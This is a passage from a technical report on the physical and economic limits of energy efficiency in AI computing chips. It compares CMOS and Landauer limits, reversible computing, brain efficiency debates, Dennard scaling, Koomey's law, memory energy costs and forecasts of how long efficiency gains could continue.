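| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
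| Capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 20 | 200 | 63 |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | 49 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

With the middle values, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use about the same, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The simulation gives a lower central value of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in most runs either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than their middle value and account for most of the total.

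The model leaves out leakage because Ho and colleagues expect it to be negligible. Eighty billion of the leaky transistors used in older chips would waste 520 watts while idle. Manufacturers have since adopted transistors with a raised fin that the gate surrounds on three sides. At the leakage reported for one such design, the same number would waste a hundredth of a watt.

Ho and colleagues compared their limit with the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16-bit numbers is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The simulation's standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the range within one standard deviation is roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's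 efficiency.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites Ho and colleagues for a limit of about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Ho and colleagues' central estimate is much lower, at about 0.2 femtojoules for 4-bit numbers and 3.4 for 16-bit ones, which leaves much more room for improvement.

### Does energy fall with the square of precision?

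The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues had to assume how energy depends on precision. Newer chips have one. The table shows trillions of operations per joule, calculated from the makers' peak speeds and rated power. It leaves out the higher speeds they quote for calculations that skip zeros.

| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
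| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

In these chips, halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per joule. It would quadruple them if the energy per operation fell with the square of the number of bits. The B300, whose designers favoured 4-bit work, is an exception, but even its operations per joule only triple from 8 bits to 4.

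A multiplier shrinks roughly with the square of the number of bits, but the energy used by the wires and memory that supply it falls only in proportion to the number of bits, because they carry each number bit by bit. Rated power is also a rough guide, because a chip may draw less than its rating in some modes. The chips on sale don't follow the square rule, though it may still hold for an ideal chip that spends nearly all its energy on multiplication.

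The 4-bit figures allow a direct comparison with the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, with no assumption about precision. The limit is about 440 times the B300's efficiency, 520 times the B200's and 650 times the MI355X's. Comparing the B200's 16-bit speed with the limit under the square rule would give a factor of only 130. The direct comparison is more reliable, and it leaves more room for improvement than the published factor of 207, even though these chips are more efficient than the H100. With the same fivefold uncertainty, the B200's factor could be anywhere from about 100 to 2,600.

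Real programs are unlikely to get all of this improvement, because the model leaves out the energy used to access memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from a separate memory chip now takes about 5 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than a hundred times the energy of one operation on an H100. Chips reduce the memory energy per operation by using each number many times after fetching it, which some calculations allow more easily than others.

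### The distance to the Landauer limit

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more efficient chips of any kind could become while still discarding information. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bit erasures per operation, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that present chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. Using the B200's 8-bit figure from the table, the gap is 6.9 orders of magnitude.

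The result depends heavily on how many bits the circuit erases. A conventional 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and each discards roughly one bit, so it erases about 120 bits in total. A circuit that lost only 10 bits would need some reversible logic to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. Assuming 120 erasures instead of 10 shrinks the gap by about one order of magnitude.

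For whole processors the uncertainty is much larger. Demaine and colleagues considered an Intel server chip with 4.3 billion transistors. If every transistor discards a bit during each computation, the chip is 67 million times closer to the Landauer limit than if it discards only the 64 bits of the number it overwrites. They expect the true figure to be somewhere between these two.

The CMOS limit is a paradigm limit and the Landauer limit is a physical bound, so a gap of a few hundred times to the first is compatible with a gap of several million times to the second. The table gives both limits for 4-bit operations and shows how far the B200 is from each. Its last row uses half of Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10 erasures, because the numbers here are half as long as theirs.

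| Level | 4-bit operations per joule | Gap from the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 9 × 10¹² | 1 |
| CMOS limit, central estimate | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 520 |
| Landauer limit, 28 bits lost (one per gate or adder) | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million |
| Landauer limit, 5 bits lost | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.7 million |

The figure in the last row is about 15,000 times the CMOS limit. A factor of 60 arises because the CMOS circuit makes about 300 switches where an ideal circuit would erase 5 bits. Another factor of 60 arises because each switch uses more energy than the Landauer limit in order to be reliable. The wires and the spread in the simulation account for the remaining factor of four. Smaller transistors would barely reduce any of these factors, so closing this part of the gap would take a different kind of computer.

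### Reversible computing

To go below the Landauer limit, a computer needs reversible gates, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs.

The Toffoli gate is a standard example. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. Toffoli gates can perform any computation if the computer has enough spare bits.

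The spare bits fill up with intermediate results, and erasing them would again dissipate at least the Landauer minimum of energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this. The computer runs the program and records each step, copies the answer to an empty part of memory, and then runs the program backwards. This returns the spare bits to their starting values, leaving only the input and the answer.

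Running a computation backwards roughly doubles the work, and recording its steps takes up memory. Demaine and colleagues give the example of a standard method for finding the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map. For 1,000 places, the ordinary method stores about a million numbers, while the reversible version stores about a billion. As a compromise, another method for the same problem can avoid about 999 in every 1,000 erasures with little extra memory.

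The electronics have to change too. Connecting a wire of capacitance C directly to a supply at voltage V wastes ½CV², however good the wire is. If the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t, the waste is only about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. If RC is 1 picosecond and the voltage takes 100 picoseconds to rise, the waste is 50 times smaller. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. The energy also has to flow back to the supply when the wire discharges, which requires a circuit that stores and returns it like a swinging pendulum.

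Running circuits slowly to save energy is expensive, because a buyer needs more chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 prices, an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If a reversible chip cost the same but ran at a tenth of the speed, a buyer would need nine extra chips, costing $270,000, to save at most $3,000 of electricity. Reversible chips would therefore make economic sense only if they were much cheaper to make, or if electricity and cooling became the main constraint. Leakage also limits the energy saved, because transistors in a slower chip leak for longer during each operation.

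Prototypes exist, but none competes with ordinary processors. Michael Frank and Tom Knight built general-purpose processors with adiabatic circuits at MIT in the 1990s. From 2012, AMD used a related technique in commercial processors to recycle some of the energy in the clock signal, which synchronizes the chip's parts. Demaine and colleagues report a saving of 24%, but AMD's supplier claimed this only for the clock network. The start-up Vaire Computing, which Frank joined, produced a test chip in 2025 designed to recover energy from an arithmetic circuit. The company's long-term goal is a 4,000-fold energy saving.

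Superconducting circuits can run adiabatically at several gigahertz, but only near 4 kelvin. Under the Carnot limit, removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 70 joules of work, and real refrigerators need several hundred or more. The circuits reduce total energy use only if they save more energy than their refrigeration consumes.

Physicists disagree about reversible computing. Demaine and colleagues write that it has no known fundamental minimum energy use, apart from any imposed by quantum physics. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists now regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter, and that much of the original theory predates the best modern tools for analysing such systems. That source is a conversation summary rather than a published proof, and no prototype has settled the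 matter.

### Lloyd's ultimate limits

The most remote limits come from quantum mechanics. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd used a theorem that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one distinct state to another, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. He calculated that a one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, however it divided the work among its parts. In a real computer, nearly all of that energy remains in the mass of its atoms and isn't used for computing. The theorem doesn't constrain present chips, because even a gate with only kT ln 2 of energy could switch in about 0.06 picoseconds, which is thousands of times shorter than a present clock cycle.

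### How close is the brain?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so people often cite it as evidence of how efficient a computer could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. He pointed out that neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can send another signal.

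Jacob Cannell, an engineer, took the opposite view. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he used three estimates to argue that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

- Reliable bits need 0.1 to 1 electronvolts each, while the Landauer limit is only about 0.02. (One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.)
- A wire works like a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies the bit to the next and loses up to an electronvolt. At 10 bits per second, all the brain's wiring would then need about 1 watt.
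- A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like an 8-bit multiplication with analog signals. This takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. For 10¹⁴ such operations per second, the total is about 0.2 watts.

Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts, roughly ten times the sum of these figures. Using the same approach, he concluded that graphics chips were within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits.

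The writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of physics don't impose any of the three energy requirements. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can recover most of that energy. The multiplication need not be analog, and a digital one could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy.

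Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which discard information and lose the energy of each signal, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He wrote that reversible computers might eventually do better but would probably be slower, larger and more sensitive to noise.

Even on those terms, Jacob Cannell's estimate for wires was the weakest part of his argument. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes rejected the picture of a wire as a row of tiles. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so neighbouring parts never hold different bits and nothing has to copy a bit from one part to the next.

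Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS estimate, suggested using a real cable to test Cannell's lower limit on energy loss, about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* gives the calculation for a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long, which receives 1 watt of signal and loses 0.906 watts as heat. By Shannon's formula, the remaining 0.094 watts could carry about 160 gigabits per second. The loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below Cannell's limit.

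The cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, and the calculation assumes a perfect code and ignores the energy the decoder uses. But the calculation shows that Cannell's figure is not a general physical limit on wires. The contest's organiser, who described himself as a layman, had been sympathetic to Cannell but came to think the tile model was probably wrong. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

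By Cannell's own figures, the brain is about as far from the Landauer limit as present chips are. At 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second and 10 watts, the brain performs 10¹³ operations per joule, close to the B200's 4-bit figure. Assuming 10 erasures per operation, this is about 6.5 orders of magnitude short of the limit, somewhat further than Yudkowsky claimed. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how much arithmetic a synaptic operation is equivalent to. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell suggests that the brain's 10¹⁴ operations might be equivalent to 10¹⁶ on a graphics chip. The brain would then be about 100 times more efficient than a B200, and the central CMOS limit would be only about five times better than the brain.

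Other experts also doubt that the brain is near the physical bound. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that this was very unlikely, and that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Wolpert noted that the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has made it efficient. The brain could be efficient in this sense and still be far from the bound, because evolution could only improve the kind of cells it had, much as chipmakers improve CMOS.

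Like a chip, the brain seems to use more energy moving information than processing it. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain's grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication and 0.05 watts for computation. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain, are designed to use less energy moving information by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and sending signals only when something changes.

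So far, neuromorphic chips have brought modest gains. Katti and colleagues list 15 trillion operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2 and 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, compared with 5.65 trillion for the H100. The H100 figure uses the speed Nvidia quotes for calculations that skip zeros. Without skipping, the figure is about 2.8 trillion. On that basis, Loihi 2 is about five times as efficient as the H100 and about three times as efficient as the B200 at 8 bits. These ratios are uncertain because the makers don't all count operations the same way.

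## Where chip progress has continued and where it has stopped

Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, at a few billion cycles per second. The number of operations a chip performs per joule kept growing, and for leading AI chips it still doubles about every two years. Before 2005, both gains came largely from making transistors smaller.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and lowering its voltage by the same factor. One generation of chips corresponds to a factor of roughly 0.7.

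1. The transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times the area, so twice as many fit on a chip.
2. Its capacitance and its voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values. The energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.34.
3. The transistor also switches faster, so the clock speed can rise by a factor of 1.43.
4. Power is energy per switch times clock speed, so each transistor uses 0.49 times as much power as before.

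Power and area both halve, so each square centimetre gives off as much heat as before. Chipmakers could therefore add transistors and raise the clock speed without better cooling. The table shows what happens if the voltage stays fixed instead.

| Quantity after one generation | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
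| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Power per square centimetre | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Chipmakers had to slow their voltage reductions because transistors leak. A transistor should block current when the voltage on its gate is below a threshold, but some electrons have enough thermal energy to get through anyway. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor's threshold must rise by 60 millivolts to cut this leakage tenfold, and by 180 millivolts to cut it a thousandfold. Real transistors need somewhat larger increases. The 60-millivolt minimum depends on temperature, not size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it.

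Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage was about 0.01% of switching power when features were a micrometre across, and roughly 10% at 100 nanometres, a size chipmakers reached in the early 2000s. The industry forecast at the time that leakage would overtake switching power within the decade. Transistors with a raised fin prevented this, but the 60-millivolt rule applies to them too.

The supply voltage has therefore fallen only from about 1.2 volts in 2004 to 0.7 today, while the spacing between transistor gates has shrunk from about 260 nanometres to 48. If the voltage had fallen in proportion, chips would now run at about 0.22 volts, and each switch would use roughly a tenth of the energy it does now.

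### The clock-speed plateau

According to Markov, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling. Early industry forecasts had expected chips of the 45-nanometre generation to run at 10 gigahertz, but when they arrived around 2008 they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Most processors have stayed near that speed, although the fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 gigahertz for short periods.

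Transistors can switch much faster than a chip's clock runs. A single logic gate in a modern chip takes about 10 picoseconds or less, well below the rough figure of 100 picoseconds that Ho and colleagues use. A clock cycle at 4 gigahertz lasts 250 picoseconds, long enough for a signal to pass through about 25 gates in a row. Designers could put fewer gates in each cycle, or raise the voltage to make every gate switch faster. Enthusiasts have run desktop processors at just over 9 gigahertz by raising the voltage and cooling the chip with liquid helium, which is far too expensive for everyday use.

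Power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of the speed, as it does for ships. A processor core that runs 20% faster then uses 73% more power. Two cores at 80% of full speed use about as much power as one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³ = 1.02), and together they can do 60% more work.

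Chipmakers therefore added cores, but extra cores only speed up programs that can divide their work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Katti and colleagues report that the performance of a single core rose almost a thousandfold between the late 1980s and 2010 and has been essentially flat since. This plateau has affected AI less, because most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, and many circuits can share that work.

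The heat a chip gives off per square centimetre has hardly changed since 2005. One of Intel's last Pentium 4 processors, from that year, was rated at 115 watts and had an area of 1.12 square centimetres, or about 100 watts per square centimetre. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 86 watts per square centimetre. It has almost 90 times as many transistors in the same area, but gives off no more heat because its clock is half as fast and each transistor uses about a fiftieth of the energy per cycle.

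### Koomey's law

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the number of operations computers perform per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000. Since 2000 it has doubled about every 2.7 years, which amounts to about a thirteenfold improvement per decade, down from a hundredfold.

The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved faster than this on some measures. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a doubling time of 3.0 years for graphics chips used in machine learning, measured on 32-bit arithmetic. For the leading AI chips at 16 bits, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures complete machines, including their cooling, and finds that their efficiency improves by 34% a year.

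Nearly all of that 34% came from new chips, because the buildings' efficiency had little room left to improve. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest data centres use about 1.1 times as much electricity as the computers inside them. The ratio can't fall below 1, so better cooling and power conversion could save at most another 9%.

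*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) compares the rated power and peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The energy needed for a trillion 16-bit operations fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 (2016) to 1.28 on the A100 (2020) and 0.44 on the B200 (2024). Efficiency grew elevenfold in the first four years and less than threefold in the next four.

The energy efficiency of the best scientific supercomputers has barely improved since 2024. The Green500 list, published by the TOP500 project, ranks supercomputers by the number of 64-bit operations they perform per joule. The best figure rose from 4.5 billion in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023 (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025, *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*). JEDI, a German machine that led the list in 2024, reached 72.73 billion (NVIDIA, *Watt a Win*). The French machine KAIROS, which still led in November 2026, reached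 73.28 billion (TOP500, 2026).

| Measure | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 1946–2000 | 59% | 1.5 years |
| Computers in general | since 2000 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Nvidia data-centre chips, 16-bit | 2016–2024 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| The same chips at their lowest precision | 2016–2024 | 72% | 1.3 years |
| AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years |
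| Green500 leader, 64-bit | 2013–2023 | about 32% | about 2.5 years |
| Green500 leader, 64-bit | 2024–2026 | under 1% | – |

The Green500 has plateaued more because of demand than because of physics. KAIROS and JEDI use the same Nvidia chip, and its successor wasn't designed for their kind of work. DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that the 1,200-watt Blackwell chip was slower than the 700-watt H100 at multiplying matrices of 64-bit numbers. Also, only 27 new machines joined the Top500 in November 2026, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up chips and memory.

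### Which gains can be repeated

Operations per joule at each chip's lowest precision grew about 127-fold in the eight years between the P100 and the B200.

Lower precision contributed a factor of about four to the gain in operations per joule from the P100 to the B200. The shortest number format fell from 16 bits to 4, and each halving roughly doubles the operations per joule on these chips.

Specialised circuits contributed another factor of about four. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, which only multiply small tables of numbers. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the V100 at 0.357 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, five times the P100's 0.071, although its transistors were only slightly better. The V100's ordinary circuits could perform about 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its tensor cores 125 trillion, so the tensor cores account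 for most of the fivefold gain.

The remaining factor of eight came from smaller transistors, lower voltage and many design improvements. An eightfold gain in eight years is a doubling every 2.7 years, the same as Koomey's figure for computers in general since 2000. AI chips improved faster than that trend because of lower precision and tensor cores.

| Source of the gain | Factor, 2016–2024 | Room for more |
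|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 4 | At most two more halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Tensor cores | 4 | Perhaps a factor of ten, from removing other circuits |
| Smaller transistors and better design | 8 | Gains continue, but each generation brings less |

A number needs at least one bit, and a neural network that uses very short numbers may need more of them to give equally good answers. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* also lists BinarEye, a 1-bit research chip from 2018, at 250 trillion operations per joule, about 28 times the B200's 4-bit figure. But BinarEye performs only 0.3 trillion operations per second, so matching the B200's 4-bit speed would take 30,000 BinarEye chips.

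Low precision can also speed up work that needs accurate answers. One supercomputer test finds an approximate solution to a large set of equations using low-precision numbers, then corrects it using higher-precision ones. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* reports that the American machine El Capitan runs 9.2 times faster this way than with 64-bit arithmetic alone. China's LineShine, which has no specialised low-precision chips, runs only 3.6 times faster.

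Designers can gain efficiency by specialising a chip, but only once for each task, because after they have removed everything the task doesn't need, only the arithmetic is left. Markov cites a 500-fold improvement in the efficiency of video decoding from dedicated circuits, but such chips are expensive to design and often can't run new algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate how far the H100 is from containing only arithmetic circuits. It has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. If a third of the chip is devoted to such arithmetic, that third uses about ten times as many transistors as bare multipliers would.

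Of the three sources, only smaller transistors have brought gains generation after generation for decades, and those gains are now much smaller. Under Dennard scaling, each generation cut the energy per switch by about two-thirds. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, claims that its 2-nanometre process (the name no longer describes any real dimension) uses 25 to 30% less power than the previous one at the same speed. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing between gates shrinks from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037, and the voltage falls to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, the energy they use per switch would fall by about 40% over the whole period.

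Headline figures often combine these gains. In 2024 Nvidia advertised a thousandfold increase in AI computing speed per chip over eight years. The 127-fold gain in efficiency accounts for most of this increase. The B200 also draws 3.3 times as much power as the P100, and Nvidia doubled the advertised speed by counting calculations that skip zeros. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises such claims for mixing levels of precision and relying on five chips. In its survey of 102 chips, speed at 32 bits grew by 51.4% a year.

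### The cost of moving data

Moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it. The table shows the energy per 16-bit number, converted from Ho and colleagues' estimates for present chips.

| Step | Energy, picojoules | Compared with one operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Sending the number across the chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Reading it from a separate memory chip | about 80 | about 530 |
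| Sending it to another chip | 16–160 | 110–1,100 |

The difference comes from the length of the wires. A wire one centimetre long has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so changing its voltage by 0.7 volts wastes about half a picojoule. The wires inside a multiplier are tens of thousands of times shorter. When transistors shrink, the multiplier shrinks with them and uses less energy, but signals crossing a large chip travel about as far as before because the chip stays about as wide. Chips also need extra gates to strengthen signals along the way, and Markov reported in 2014 that these made up 50 to 80% of the gates in fast chips.

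An H100 working at full speed uses about 150 of its 700 watts for arithmetic, if each operation takes 0.15 picojoules. Reading from memory at its full rate of 3.35 terabytes per second would take another 134 watts. Much of the rest goes to moving data within the chip and controlling the circuits.

Chips can save most of the memory energy by using each number many times. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about 2 billion operations but moves only 3 million numbers in and out, if the chip can hold them while it works. The memory then adds about 0.12 picojoules per operation. Multiplying one table by a single column uses each entry of the table only once, and the memory adds about 40 picojoules per operation. A language model writing text for one user mostly does the second kind of multiplication. Data centres save much of this energy by serving many users at once, so that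 each number read from memory helps to answer all of them.

Supercomputers are also much slower when they have to keep fetching new data. LineShine performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, which reuses its data many times. On a test that fetches new data for almost every operation, it performs 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or 1% as many, according to TOP500 (2026).

Peak operations per joule is an incomplete measure of progress in AI computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory and better software probably explain part of the difference.

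### Electricity against hardware

At 2023 prices, five years of electricity for a $30,000 H100 cost about $3,000. A chip that did the same work with half the energy would save its owner $1,500, or 5% of the purchase price. A chip that did twice as much work with the same energy would replace a second $30,000 chip. Buyers who aren't short of power therefore have a much stronger reason to pay for speed than for lower energy use.

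Nvidia's recent designs are consistent with this incentive. The B300 draws 40% more power than the B200 and is about two-thirds faster at 4-bit arithmetic, so it performs only a fifth more 4-bit operations per joule. It performs about a fifth fewer 16-bit operations per joule.

Electricity matters more for a whole site, because the chips also need processors, networks and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that Colossus, a machine built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has hardware worth $7 billion and needs 300 megawatts of power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity would cost about $1.3 billion, or 19% of the hardware cost.

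The price of an AI chip includes a large profit. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of powering a chip is becoming comparable to the cost of making it. If competition cut the price of an H100 to $5,000, electricity would make up 38% of the chip's five-year cost instead of 9%, and buyers would have a much stronger reason to save energy.

### When power is scarce

For many years efficiency kept pace with demand. Wiesner and colleagues report that data centres did 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Demand from AI has since outgrown the gains in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, while the power needed to train the largest models has been doubling every year. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months.

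Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and in some regions a large data centre waits several years for a grid connection. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked sites with enough power. Some developers don't wait for the grid, and Wiesner and colleagues report that Colossus runs mainly on gas turbines.

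Under a fixed power limit, a more efficient chip lets the owner run more chips, as well as cutting the electricity bill. Suppose a data centre rents out chips around the clock for $2 an hour each. Each chip costs $35,000, lasts five years and uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networks, which is about the same as each chip at Colossus.

- Rent brings in about $17,500 a year.
- The chip costs $7,000 a year and its electricity $1,300.
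- The owner keeps about $9,200, or $6,100 for each kilowatt.

Saving a kilowatt cuts the electricity bill by about $880 a year. If the owner can use that kilowatt to run more chips, it brings in another $6,100 a year. This calculation leaves out the cost of the building, and the added benefit depends on high chip rents. If chips rented for about 95 cents an hour, the owner would only break even on each extra one, and saving a kilowatt would be worth no more than the electricity.

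The benefit of efficiency also disappears if the owner can't get more chips. Chips and power were both scarce in 2026, so efficiency was worth more to some companies than to others. A company with spare grid capacity and too few chips would still choose the fastest chip.

### Factories and lithography machines

A factory for the most advanced chips costs about $20 billion or more, up from roughly $1 billion in the early 1990s. In 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, which includes six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Around 2000, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete to do so.

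Chipmakers can bear these costs because they sell so many chips. If a $20 billion factory processes 30,000 silicon wafers a month for five years, it costs about $11,000 per wafer. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the factory costs less than $200 per chip, or less than $400 per working chip if half are faulty. At a tenth of that output, the cost per chip would be ten times as high. Chipmakers can therefore afford another generation only if they expect to sell enormous numbers of chips, a condition that Concorde's makers could not meet.

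The most expensive single machines in chipmaking are the ones that print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The standard model costs roughly $200 million, and its smallest spot is about 20 nanometres wide by Abbe's formula. A newer model costs nearly $400 million and has larger mirrors that reduce the spot to about 12 nanometres.

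Intel bought the first of the newer machines. TSMC decided to skip them for its next few generations and use the older machines more cleverly. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said in 2024 that he liked the new machine's capabilities but not its price.

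## Which pattern computing for AI is likely to follow

The fields compared suggest three forecasts for AI hardware. Chips may approach their energy limit, as codes approached the Shannon limit, or stop at an economic optimum, as airliners did. Engineers may also get around the limit by adding chips, as they added cells to mobile phone networks, or by changing the device, as they did with hollow-core fibre. More than one forecast can come true, because companies can add chips while each generation improves a little.

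### How long the gaps would take to close

The central estimate of the CMOS limit is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, or 7.7 doublings. Computers in general have doubled their efficiency every 2.7 years since 2000, and at that pace chips would reach this limit in about 21 years. The Landauer limit for 8-bit arithmetic is 6.5 orders of magnitude away, or 21.6 doublings, which would take about 58 years at the same pace.

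The table shows how much the answer depends on the pace of progress. The last row assumes that progress comes only from smaller transistors, with a new process every three years that cuts power by 25 to 30%.

| Pace | Years per doubling | 207-fold gain (H100 to CMOS limit) | 520-fold gain (B200 to CMOS limit, 4-bit) | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in general since 2000 | 2.7 | 21 years | 24 years | 58 years |
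| Leading AI chips, 16-bit | 2.0 | 15 years | 18 years | 43 years |
| Smaller transistors alone | 5.8–7.2 | 45–56 years | 53–65 years | 126–156 years |

One recent measurement suggests a much faster pace. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) finds that the accuracy per joule of language models run on a user's own machine rose 18-fold in 16 months. Better models multiplied it by 3.0 and better chips by 5.9. If chips kept up that pace, they would reach the CMOS limit in four years. But accuracy per joule also rises when faster memory lets a chip finish sooner. Better chips raised accuracy per watt by a factor of only 1.7.

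Katti and colleagues put the limit much nearer, at about 100 femtojoules per operation. They write that progress is already flattening and that going further will take new devices and materials. Nvidia's H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, so by that estimate only a factor of seven would remain, or about eight years of progress. But Nvidia's B300 already uses about 93 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so the limit can't apply to every precision, though it may be a fair guide to 16-bit work on present designs.

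### Closing in on the limit

Error-correcting codes approached the Shannon limit because each further decibel of improvement was still valuable, a proof showed that better codes existed, and anyone could copy a good design. AI chips meet the first condition better than the other two.

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) explains why developers will keep wanting more efficient computing. It models a language model's remaining error as falling with a small power (0.063) of the computing used. Each doubling of computing therefore removes only about 4% of that error, and halving the error would take about 60,000 times as much computing. Developers can't buy all of that with larger budgets, so they need efficiency to keep doubling.

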